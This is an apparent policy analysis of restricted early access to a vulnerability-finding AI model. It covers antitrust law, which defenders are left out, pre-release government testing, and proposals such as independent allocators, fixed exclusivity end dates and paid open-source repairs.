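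A researcher could compare the share price of Palo Alto Networks with that of an excluded rival such as Fortinet in the days after 7 April, but the result would be hard to interpret because Anthropic announced the model and the partners together. Later announcements by individual firms, such as those by IBM in May and Rapid7 in June, would give a cleaner comparison. Contract records would be better still because they would show whether buyers had switched.

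The lobbying for access that Axios reported doesn't show whether early access entrenches large firms, because a firm afraid of hackers would lobby just as hard as one afraid of its competitors.

### The case against the programme, and the replies

Critics see early access as another advantage for companies that already have many. In 2025, before Glasswing existed, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology firms, argued more generally that hyperscalers will win whatever happens to the price of AI. If computing power stays scarce, they control the supply. If models become cheap, the companies that own the popular products and the data centres can add AI to them at low cost. When the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a cheap model in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17% in a day, but those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose.

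If Microsoft wins because it dominates business software, a few months of early access to Mythos Preview may have added little. But a company with that many customers can turn a short lead into sales much faster than a start-up can. AI Now points out that Microsoft already sells security features that require a premium subscription to its cloud, so it has a way to charge for better protection.

Barnett (2026), a scholar sceptical of antitrust action against large technology firms in AI, objects that a "popular narrative" about these companies has spread through government and academia. In Glasswing's case, the lack of market data supports some of that scepticism, but it doesn't show that the critics are wrong, particularly as the programme is less than a year old.

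The main reply to the critics is that someone has to get access first, and it should be the makers of the most widely used software. ABI Research's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* agrees in part, calling limited access practical because it helps these vendors deal with the threats that could do the most damage, but it adds that such access compounds differences in market power. The vendors' users also benefit, including small competitors of Microsoft that run Windows.

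That is a good reason to include Microsoft, but it doesn't explain making its competitors wait. The reason to make them wait is that every additional user is another account an attacker could steal. This reason was strong in March, when no outsider had a comparable model, and weakened with each release from a rival developer.

Anthropic also gave up sales by withholding the model, which counts against the suspicion that it was creating scarcity to help itself or its partners. But it may have lost fewer sales than it appears, because the White House doubted that it had enough computing power to serve even 70 more organisations. Whatever a developer's motives, rivals excluded from early access are at the same disadvantage.

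### What competition law would require

An exclusive-dealing agreement stops one company from doing business with another's competitors. In the United States, it is usually unlawful only if it shuts rivals out of a substantial part of a market. A claim against Glasswing would require evidence that partners had promised to avoid other developers' models, or that Anthropic had promised not to supply the partners' rivals. No such promise is publicly known. Five of Glasswing's launch partners appeared in OpenAI's programme within ten days, and Anthropic admitted at least one more security vendor by June.

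Refusal to supply would be hard to prove as well. A company can normally choose its customers, and US law makes only narrow exceptions, for companies with monopoly power or close to it. In the European Union, a dominant company may have to supply something that others cannot do without, if refusing would eliminate effective competition and the company has no objective justification. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's Court of Justice relaxed the "cannot do without" condition for platforms built with outside users in mind. An excluded security vendor might have the best claim, since Anthropic competes with it through Claude Security. But Anthropic could argue that it is not dominant because GPT-5.5 is on sale, and the danger of misuse is a plausible justification for refusing.

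The law is stricter when competitors agree to exclude others. Singh argues that Glasswing could count as a concerted refusal to deal under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. Courts can condemn some such agreements "per se", without weighing their benefits. As far as the public record shows, Anthropic chose the members. If Google or CrowdStrike had a say over whether its competitors could join, Singh's case would be much stronger. Without evidence of that, a court would more likely apply the rule of reason, weighing the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits.

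Information exchange is the antitrust concern that best fits the programme, because the members include direct competitors and Anthropic expects them to share what they learn. Singh notes that, in the Justice Department's view, exchanging information can be illegal even if nobody fixes prices. The legal risk depends heavily on what members share. CrowdStrike can tell Palo Alto Networks about a bug in a shared Linux component with little risk, but sharing product plans, customer lists or prices would be riskier.

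The US antitrust agencies' 2014 policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information is still in force. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, argues that the statement covers technical details such as suspicious internet addresses but not newer subjects such as jailbreaks. The institute wants a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which companies could work together on AI security without fear of prosecution, and cites Glasswing as one reason. Felstead (2026) argues in Lawfare's *How Antitrust Scrutiny Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that labs' fear of antitrust scrutiny can discourage useful cooperation on safety.

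The institute's proposed safe harbour would not protect every access programme. The proposal adopts a list by Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), of features that should disqualify a collaboration, including "exclusionary access rules lacking technical or investment-based justification". A developer could be disqualified on that ground if it kept a competitor of its partners waiting for access after similar models were on general sale.

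Safety may not in itself be a defence under antitrust law. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warns against using other kinds of benefit to offset harm to competition, and thinks a Supreme Court decision about professional engineers arguably rules this out. If so, Anthropic would have to defend Glasswing on competitive grounds. It could argue that it would have released the model to nobody if it couldn't restrict access, so the programme added to what was on the market.

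Singh proposes a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. A letter doesn't rule out a later case but makes one much less likely. The department could examine how long the exclusivity lasts, what the members share and whether security requires the restrictions. It issued several such letters quickly during the Covid-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate on protective equipment. Most of the Chamber's experts also preferred guidance or review letters to a legal exemption, although the Chamber had asked them about agreements to slow AI releases, which more obviously threaten competition.

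### What the authorities have done

No competition authority appears to have acted against an access programme. In February the Justice Department and the FTC opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, to replace guidelines they withdrew in December 2024. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) lists conditional dealing and information sharing among the inquiry's subjects. Both could matter for Glasswing, which did not exist when the inquiry opened. The agencies took comments until 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026).

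In April, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said his team discussed information sharing and collaboration among AI companies every day, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*. His remark came after news that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese copying of their models. In September, another senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

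By then the argument had moved to AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption that would let them agree to slow down development. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A private lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of already coordinating a slowdown, which could have harmed paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A court's view of how far AI rivals may cooperate could also affect access programmes, although the suit is not about them.

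EU competition commissioner Teresa Ribera complained in June that "mega-powerful companies" were using AI to entrench their influence. MLex (2026) reports that Ribera also cited the US suspension of Mythos as a warning about depending on foreign technology, but she announced no case. Two weeks later, the European Commission was still trying to get access to Mythos for the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

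The Commission's closest case concerns Meta, which restricted other companies' AI assistants on WhatsApp. Stephenson Harwood's *Competition law meets AI* explains that the Commission has considered ordering Meta to restore the earlier terms while the case continues, because damage to a fast-moving market could be irreversible. A security vendor excluded from early access could argue for a similar interim order, since an ordinary investigation would outlast any head start. But Meta controls WhatsApp and was withdrawing access that other companies already had, whereas Anthropic was releasing a new model in stages, and its customers could buy a competitor's model by the end of April.

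## Who is left out, and what it costs them

Access programmes still give some protection to organisations outside them, because a fix from Microsoft or Apple reaches every customer who installs it. But those organisations miss the chance to search their own systems for flaws with these models before attackers have comparable ones. The loss is greatest for organisations that run unusual software or install updates slowly.

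By December 2026, few defenders in the United States were refused access outright. A rural hospital could apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, but it might have no staff who could run the model or act on the results.

### Small banks, hospitals and utilities

In April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of major banks to Washington to discuss the risk from Mythos Preview. The direct warnings went to the largest and most interconnected banks, according to *Claude Mythos Warnings Reach Credit Unions and Community Banks*, a blog post by the software vendor Multimodal. JPMorganChase was already a launch partner, and four other big American banks were testing the model that month.

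Most banks are far smaller. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, supervised 727 banks with less than $1 billion in assets and 57 with more than $10 billion (OCC, 2025). A small bank usually rents its core system, the software that records accounts and payments, from an outside company. If that company fixes a flaw on its own servers, all its client banks are safer the same day.

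The supplier can't check the rest of the bank's systems, such as its website, its staff's laptops and the links between products from different companies. Graham Lee, chief executive of the South African bank Capitec, told TechCentral that Mythos stood out for finding several weaknesses that work together and automating an attack on them. Each supplier can patch its own product, but only the bank, or someone it hires, can check how the products fit together.

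Some US banks without access to Mythos asked whether more banks should have it and whether JPMorgan had received an unfair advantage, TechCentral reports, citing Reuters. The head of the OCC has testified that AI opportunities should be open to all banks that want them "rather than a privileged few", according to Tandem's *What are the regulators saying about artificial intelligence* (2026). That remark was about AI in general, and the OCC doesn't decide who gets Mythos.

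The OCC's practical advice to banks that spring did not require access to a restricted model. Banks that use multi-factor authentication, install patches promptly and monitor their systems with AI tools will cope better, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2026).

Cyber Daily's *US banking regulators pause cyber exams to allow Mythos patching* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve and the OCC paused some cybersecurity examinations in May to give banks time to patch. New York's financial regulator issued an advisory on frontier AI the same month. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026) says examiners will probably ask how institutions weighed the advisory's recommendations, and that banks may pass obligations on to their suppliers by contract. A small New York bank may therefore have to explain how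 it prepared for a model it could not try.

Rural hospitals and utilities also depend on software suppliers, but they often run the software on their own machines and have to install each update themselves. A water company may wait for planned maintenance before updating the computers that control its pumps.

Suppose a hospital's suppliers publish 10 fixes a month and the hospital installs each one after 30 days. On a typical day, it has 10 known flaws open. If the suppliers start publishing 22 fixes a month, roughly the rise Mosk estimated for Glasswing partners relative to Chinese firms, the hospital will have 22 open flaws unless it installs fixes faster. A large bank that installs fixes within three days goes from one open flaw to about two.

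The hospital also gains, because each patch it installs removes a flaw that an attacker might have found later. But the 30 days it takes to install a patch are riskier than before, because a model can now quickly turn the patch into a working exploit.

A small utility's supplier may be among the vendors that Anthropic added in June, but the utility has to ask the supplier to find out.

### Open-source maintainers

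Other people's access also gives open-source maintainers more work than they can do. They were already getting large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports when Anthropic began sending them better ones. Anthropic's reports are normally checked first and include a detailed write-up, but some maintainers still asked the company to slow down.

Some maintainers wanted the findings sooner, and by late May Anthropic had passed on 1,129 unchecked bugs at their request. It had not yet reported 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity, so part of the delay came from Anthropic itself.

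Severe bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. If a project receives ten such reports at once and its two volunteers fix them one at a time, four bugs will still be open at the customary 90-day disclosure deadline. The finder must then either publish unpatched flaws or wait longer. Sending reports more slowly is easier on the volunteers, but it leaves the flaws in the code, where an attacker could also find them with a model.

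Access to the model would solve only part of the problem. Mythos can draft a patch, as it does for many Glasswing partners, but a maintainer still has to make sure the patch doesn't break the programs that depend on the project. Small software companies may face similar pressure, because established bug hunters have moved from the partners' code to other companies' code.

When maintainers do keep up, many outsiders benefit. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. The maintainers have patched it, but a company that makes home routers with wolfSSL still has to include the new version in its own update, and owners have to install that update. Cheap devices that no longer get updates will probably keep the flaw for as long as they are in use.

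### Africa

In *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, a paper for a June conference in Addis Ababa, Gorsky (2026) argues that Africa is outside the programmes in every respect. The continent doesn't build frontier models, lacks the means to operate them and can't obtain the best ones. Gorsky writes that no African government, operator or university was a member of Glasswing.

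The public record is consistent with that claim but can't confirm it. The Financial Times named 14 countries in the June expansion, none of them African, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Anthropic said there were more than 15, so the list is missing at least one country even if the United States is added to it. Gorsky's evidence is thin. The paper cites only unspecified "public materials" from Anthropic for the membership, and it dates the release of Mythos to autumn 2025, about half a year too early.

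Gorsky argues that no African decision can remove the barrier developers set by choosing their partners, but that African countries can do something about other barriers. These include shortages of skilled people, computing power, electricity and capital, and reliance on Chinese network equipment.

The barrier set by developers looks less absolute than Gorsky suggests, because an African company could at least apply. Capitec formally applied for Mythos Preview, cleared a first stage with Amazon Web Services and was in direct talks with Anthropic by 22 April. It doesn't seem to have announced the outcome.

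Even the public version of Claude was unavailable in the Democratic Republic of Congo until September 2026, and people there used workarounds such as VPNs to reach it (Mbaya, 2026, *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party*). So Anthropic's public release of Fable in the summer did not officially reach them. The country's digital ministry credited the September change to its outreach to Anthropic. Neither side has explained what was agreed, but the episode suggests that African governments may have some influence over access.

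Among the shortages at home, the lack of skilled workers probably matters most. Nigeria had 8,352 cybersecurity professionals in 2023 and the United States had 482,985, according to the industry body ISC2. That is roughly one for every 27,000 Nigerians and one for every 700 Americans. Gorsky's figures on power and data centres are less relevant to access, because customers use Mythos over the internet on servers elsewhere. A country needs its own data centres and electricity mainly to build or host such models itself.

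Africa's reliance on Chinese equipment limits how much patches can help. Gorsky estimates that Huawei built 70% of the continent's 4G networks. Anthropic's ownership rule bars Huawei from using Claude, so African phone companies that rely on Huawei can't expect it to search their equipment with Mythos. Huawei can still use other models, and African users of Windows, iPhones and Linux get the same patches as everyone else.

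Much of the harm already visible in Africa is the kind that software patches don't prevent. *INTERPOL Ties AI to 55% of African Cybercrime* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that AI now enables 55% of reported cybercrime on the continent and that losses have more than doubled to $484 million. Gorsky describes criminals using forged documents and generated faces to get past identity checks on mobile-money services. A model that finds software bugs would do little to stop them.

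Exclusion also affects African organisations unequally. MyBroadband reports that most South African firms were excluded from early access, and cites a security industry warning that this could widen the gap between organisations that can test their systems against AI attacks and those that can't. Standard Bank was also excluded, but it has more than 350 security staff and says many of its suppliers are directly testing frontier AI tools. A small lender without such suppliers gets much less indirect help.

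South Africa's Prudential Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, warned them that frontier AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. It did not see an immediate crisis, but it expected more incidents that hit several institutions at once through shared technology.

### Europe, India and Japan

European banks also started behind American ones. In mid-April, several banking and regulatory sources in Europe told Reuters they knew of no European financial institution with access to Mythos. By then, Anthropic was preparing to offer it to European banks, according to Retail Banker International.

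Public authorities waited longer. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was reportedly part of the June expansion. It began testing only in September, after months of talks, and received Mythos 5 when Mythos 5.1 was already out, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The American suspension of Mythos in June probably caused some of the delay, but three months is still a long wait when head starts are this short.

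The Financial Times' list for June includes India and Japan, along with Australia, Canada, South Korea and several European countries. It shows where the new members were based, but not whether the Indian or Japanese government could test the model.

TechCrunch describes the listed countries as friendly to the United States. Political alignment could explain the selection, but so could Anthropic's preference for software with more than 100 million users, since rich and populous countries have more companies that make such software. Either way, a small country without a major software maker has little chance of being selected.

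### The UK AI Security Institute

Evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute test what a model can do and how it could be misused. They need early access so they can report before release, while the developer can still change the model's safeguards. Leading developers have voluntarily given the British institute this access since 2023. In April it found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

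Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing it on 1 September. This was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Next Web. OpenAI, which released GPT-6 Astra around the same time, let the institute test it before launch.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, "because they're American companies".

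The White House had asked for a delay, not a permanent ban. A short delay would do the institute little harm if it still got each model before the public did. But Kelly (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies had released new models two days before the report. If American testing lasts until the day of release, the British testers can no longer influence the safeguards at launch.

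On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had already reversed the request. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (Rozen, 2026). The reversal followed private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

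Other countries had a stake in the dispute because the institute publishes many of its results. TechCentral quoted the institute's assessment of Mythos Preview to South African readers, whose banks mostly had no access. The institute's comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 and Chinese models also help other governments estimate how much time they have. A country without its own testing body can't easily replace that information.

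For outsiders, American testing is a poor substitute for British testing. Officials had reportedly told CAISI, the British institute's US counterpart, to pause its public reports. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said the British institute had more overall capacity than CAISI. If the institute had lost access permanently while CAISI's reports remained paused, the public would have had to rely much more on what developers said about their own models.

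The reversal restores access but doesn't guarantee it. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute has "no teeth" if it depends on developers volunteering their models, and wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, thinks any British strategy that relies on the testing institute for more than two years is "unserious", because the US government increasingly treats the country's lead in AI as a security asset.

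### When attackers catch up

An excluded defender is in danger from the time attackers can use a model comparable to Mythos until the defender has fixed the worst flaws in its own systems. A launch partner that began in March could do much of that work before attackers had such a model.

A city water company might get access in the same week as a criminal group. The criminals could use the model that night to look for flaws in the company's public systems. The company would have to sign a contract, scan its systems, work out which findings are real, wait for suppliers to fix their products and install the updates during planned maintenance. If that takes five months, the criminals have five months to find at least one way in. An early-access partner that needed the same five months but started in mid-March was finished in August.

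Gorsky describes the same mismatch on a larger scale. The threat grows over months, but training enough skilled people and building up computing power takes years. Attackers who use an open-weight model don't have to apply for access.

The danger should be greatest for organisations with weak defences. Quinn reports in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that the British institute could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Organisations without early access already have the fixes from Glasswing if they use common software and keep it up to date, but one that runs a custom billing system from 2009 has hardly any of them.

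In June, Anthropic forecast that many comparable models would arrive between December 2026 and June 2027. By then, outsiders who used OpenAI's programme or Anthropic's code scans will have had time to prepare. Defenders who could use neither, for lack of staff, money or eligibility, are most at risk. VulnCheck's figures showed no surge in attacks in the first half of 2026, but they provide little evidence about the danger period because most of those months came before comparable models were widely available.

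### The risk of admitting more users

The main reply to these complaints is that giving access to more organisations makes it more likely that the model reaches someone who would misuse it. Suppose each organisation has a 0.1% chance that someone steals its access during the head start, and that the thefts are independent. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one theft is about 5%. It rises to 18% with 200 and 86% with 2,000. The real probabilities are unknown, and they would probably be higher than average for small organisations with poor security.

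Some excluded banks accept this reasoning. Standard Bank said developers should not widely release models with strong cyber skills until they understand the risks and have security measures in place. Lee of Capitec, who was trying to get access, praised Anthropic for giving it to defenders first.

The damage from a theft depends on what the thief takes. A criminal with a stolen account can use the model until the developer notices and closes the account. A state that copies the model's parameters can run it indefinitely and remove the safeguards. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the British institute, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Keeping a rural hospital off the list does not prevent that kind of theft, because the hospital never holds the parameters.

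The risk that account holders will misuse a model has been a weaker reason for limiting early access to a few partners since October, when Anthropic opened its lowest tier to individual researchers. That risk is still a reason not to give the water company a model that writes exploits on request, but it is a much weaker reason not to give the company a list of the security flaws in its own systems.

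## Ways to widen access without handing the model to attackers

For most small organisations, the safest way to widen access is to share a restricted model's findings, not the model itself. A trusted body runs the model on an organisation's code and sends back a list of flaws with suggested patches, so the organisation has no account that a criminal could steal. The US government has set up a clearinghouse that could do part of this work, but it has published almost nothing about the results. The other options change who gets a place in an access programme, how long access stays exclusive, or who pays for repairs.

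### What a place is worth

A developer that can't admit everyone at once needs some way to compare applicants. A simple formula is:

value of a place = people protected × chance of finding a serious flaw the organisation would otherwise miss × chance of fixing it − expected harm from misuse

Anthropic's estimate of 100 million people covers only the first term. The table uses invented numbers to apply the whole formula to a hyperscaler and to a company that sells control software to water utilities.

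| | Hyperscaler | Water-system vendor |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | 500 million | 40 million |
| Chance of finding a serious flaw it would otherwise miss | 2% | 50% |
| Chance of fixing it | 90% | 60% |
| **Expected benefit** | 9 million | 12 million |
| Chance that someone misuses its access | 0.1% | 1% |
| People harmed if that happens | 100 million | 100 million |
| **Expected harm** | 0.1 million | 1 million |
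| **Value of a place** | 8.9 million | 11 million |

The hyperscaler scores only 2% in the second row because its large security team would find most of its serious flaws anyway. The harm from misuse is equally large for both, since a thief gets the same model from either.

The vendor should come first here, although the hyperscaler reaches 12.5 times as many people and is a tenth as likely to lose control of its access. The vendor's combined chance of finding and fixing a flaw is about 17 times as high (30% against 1.8%). Leaving misuse aside, a smaller organisation should come first when its advantage in finding and fixing flaws is greater than its disadvantage in reach. The vendor would stay ahead unless its chance of misuse rose above 3.1% or its chance of fixing the flaw fell below about 50%.

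Small changes in the estimates can change this ranking, though. The hyperscaler would go first if its chance of finding an otherwise missed flaw were 2.5% instead of 2%. Nobody can estimate that chance to within half a percentage point, so the formula is more useful for showing what a decision depends on than for ranking partners. It also counts all losses equally, although a week without clean water is much worse than a week without email.

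A developer could admit both companies, of course. The order matters when it is short of computing power or of staff to vet applicants.

### Reasons and appeals

Under a fair procedure, the developer would publish its criteria and roughly how much each one counts. A named employee would decide on each application, and a rejected applicant would get written reasons and could appeal to someone else. Anthropic already publishes the evidence it wants for each tier and lets rejected applicants try again after a week. But reapplying isn't an appeal, because the same team can reject the applicant again for the same reasons.

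*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) is about decisions to train and deploy frontier systems, but its tests also apply fairly well to access programmes. It calls for every important decision to have an identifiable owner, a date and numbers that outsiders can check, and for people to be able to challenge it before it takes effect.

A developer could follow this by sending a provisional refusal and allowing a few days for a reply. Each quarter it could publish how many applicants it refused and how many refusals it changed after a challenge. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge the most informative figure. If the grounds for a refusal are secret, their approach would still require the developer to record the decision and say why and for how long it is withholding the details.

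Appeals have to be quick, because some of the partners' rivals waited only about six weeks for a rough equivalent of Mythos Preview, and a 30-day appeal would have taken up most of that time. Criminals can use published criteria to set up a company that appears eligible. The developer can limit this by publishing its eligibility criteria but keeping its fraud checks private.

### An allocator independent of the developer

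Even if a developer gives good reasons for its decisions and allows appeals, it is still choosing among its own customers, investors and competitors. An independent allocator could make the choice instead. The developer would say how many places it can support and set minimum security requirements. Organisations would apply to the allocator, which would rank them under published rules. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually host Glasswing's work, but no developer appears to have given such a body the power to choose partners.

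The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University is a plausible candidate. It has long passed reports between the people who find flaws and the companies that have to fix them, and it doesn't sell a competing product. But it relies on federal money, and experts already doubt that it has enough analysts. The Linux Foundation knows open-source projects well, but it is a Glasswing partner itself.

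Funding would also be awkward. Rosenbacke and colleagues call an outside checker independent only if the organisation it checks neither pays nor controls it. A levy on all frontier developers, fixed before anyone applies, would come closer to that standard than a grant from Anthropic.

The developer would probably insist on a veto, since people will blame it if a partner misuses the model. An unlimited veto would leave the developer still choosing the partners, but a veto seems reasonable if the developer has to give a security reason and the allocator publishes how often the developer uses it.

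### Reserved places for small and public bodies

A developer or allocator could also reserve a share of places, say a fifth, for small companies and public bodies. These applicants would compete only with one another, so a town's water department would not have to outrank Microsoft to get a place.

Many local governments could not use early access to a model without help. StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 80% of local government respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees. Only 35% of local governments met a benchmark for good security practice, compared with 46% of state governments. In some towns, one person handles both IT and security.

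So it may be better to give the place to an intermediary that serves many small bodies. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, announced a pilot of this kind with OpenAI on 4 September. State, local, tribal and territorial governments will use OpenAI's technology to find and confirm flaws, decide which are most urgent and repair them. The centre also runs an information-sharing group for these governments. The group lost federal support last year when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ended its agreement with the centre.

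Reserved places can still go to the wrong applicants. If the only test is size, a well-staffed software start-up could take a place meant for a county hospital. If the intermediary chooses whom to help, it may favour governments that are already good at writing applications. Sharing accounts also creates a security risk, because a single theft could expose every town that uses the account.

### Fixed end dates

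On the first day, the developer could announce when the partners' exclusive access will end. After that date, other defenders that pass the security checks could use the same model. This would not require releasing it to the public.

The 90-day rule for disclosing software flaws is a useful precedent because it stops a vendor from delaying a repair indefinitely by asking for more time. An access programme could similarly run for 90 days, with one 45-day extension if an outside reviewer agreed that there was a specific danger.

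If Anthropic had applied this rule from the launch of Glasswing on 7 April, exclusivity would have ended on 6 July, or on 20 August with the extension. Approved applicants got direct use of Mythos in October, so the rule would have given them access about three months earlier, or seven weeks earlier with the extension. A stricter rule would also end exclusivity as soon as another developer sold an equally capable model.

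The main danger of an end date is that it arrives before the safeguards or the vetting staff are ready. A developer might also delay the launch to gain time, which would hurt the partners without helping anyone else. But an end date needs no new institution, and it directly addresses the risk that a firm stays permanently a few months ahead of its rivals. Executive Order 14409 limits how long the government can have a model before the partners do, and could set a similar limit for the partners.

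### Paying maintainers to repair code

Credits help maintainers who want to look for bugs, but do much less for volunteers who already have more bug reports than they have time to read.

In a programme that pays for repairs, a foundation would choose projects that a lot of other software depends on, or take applications from maintainers. It would pay the maintainer, or a contractor the maintainer accepts, to check reports and to write and test patches. The maintainer would still decide what goes into the code.

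Anthropic has done some of this. It donated cash to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF at launch, and in May it announced a partnership with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers process and sort bug reports. It also promised to scan any open-source package it adopts for its own use. If other large users of open-source code did the same and also paid for the repairs, much of the cost would fall on companies that benefit from the code.

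Repairs need not be enormously expensive. By early November Anthropic had reported almost 4,500 open-source flaws for which it knew of no patch. If each took three days to fix at $800 a day, repairing them all would cost about $11 million, compared with the $100 million in credits that Anthropic offered Glasswing participants. The time and daily rate are guesses, and some of the findings aren't worth fixing. But even three times that cost would be well below the face value of the credits.

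Paying a fixed sum per patch gives people a reason to pick easy bugs, so paying for time is probably better. A contractor's patch still needs review by a maintainer who knows the code, and some volunteers don't want a second job, however well it pays.

The executive order does little for maintainers here. Section 2(e) requires the White House budget office to look for federal grant money that could go to applicants developing advanced AI tools to detect flaws, but Mythos-class models have already made that part of the job much easier.

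### Scanning code for others

Anthropic has shown on a large scale that people can benefit from a restricted model without having access to it. By 22 May it had run Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Before reporting a flaw, one of six outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, reproduced it, reassessed its severity and checked for an existing fix.

Of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, human reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. Without this check, the recipients would have wasted time on the roughly one in ten reports that were false and treated many less serious bugs as emergencies.

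Closed commercial software needs a slightly different procedure, because the owner has to hand over its source code. A water-system vendor, for example, would apply to the scanning body, prove that it owns the code and upload it to an isolated computer. The body would run the model, check the results and return the confirmed flaws with suggested patches but no working exploits. It would then delete the code. Anthropic's Claude Security product already offers business customers a similar scan, but they still need staff who can act on the results.

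The 2025 method for choosing partners also has a proposed stronger version, in which a government or developer keeps a highly capable model to itself and uses it to run simulated attacks for other organisations. These tests could reveal weaknesses in how a hospital has connected its systems, which a scan of one supplier's code would miss. They also carry more risk, since a careless test could interrupt equipment that patients depend on.

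A scanning body would hold a list of unpatched flaws in many owners' software, which hackers would want to steal. But a stolen list exposes only the products on it, and it loses value as their users install patches. By contrast, a thief with a stolen account for the model can search any software for flaws until the model's developer notices.

In the invented example, suppose the scanning body knows the product less well than the vendor does, so its chance of finding a serious flaw is 45% rather than the vendor's 50%. Suppose also a 1% chance that the findings leak and put the vendor's 40 million people at risk. The expected benefit is 10.8 million and the expected harm is 0.4 million, for a net benefit of 10.4 million. That is nearly as good as giving the vendor a place in the programme, and it doesn't use one up.

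### What Gold Eagle has delivered

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, with the National Security Agency, CISA and the national cyber director. The clearinghouse was meant to prevent organisations from duplicating each other's software scans, find and confirm flaws, and coordinate repairs. The administration launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline.

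Reports arrive through VINCE, an online system at Carnegie Mellon. Software sorts and ranks them, and CERT/CC's analysts decide which to raise with the companies or volunteers responsible for the code. Participation is voluntary, and Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs and does not order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

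CISA presents Gold Eagle as a way to collect and confirm reports that AI tools generate, and to remove duplicates. That is only part of what the order describes. A small water company first needs someone to search its systems, and CISA's description does not include that.

Security experts disagree about how useful the clearinghouse will be. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said it could have real value if it confirms findings, removes duplicates and gets fixes to everyone affected. She doubted that it could prevent duplicate scanning, since researchers outside the programme will keep scanning whatever they like. Dan Lorenc of the software security firm Chainguard thought organisations had already become much better at separating real flaws from false ones.

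The government's clearest advantage is knowing which weaknesses hostile states and criminal gangs are likely to target. It can tell a utility which patch to install first, or how to protect an industrial system that the utility can't patch. Alex Stamos accepts that someone should do this work but thinks it belongs to CISA, as Congress intended. He thinks the government should rebuild the agency's staff instead of putting the Treasury in charge.

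Capacity is another problem. Moussouris said that CERT/CC can't afford enough analysts, and Cybersecurity Dive warns that reports could wait weeks or months. The clearinghouse also has to work alongside at least three new industry projects: IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, the Linux Foundation's Akrites and Chainguard's Athena. Details of a flaw have more chances to leak if they reach several of these projects.

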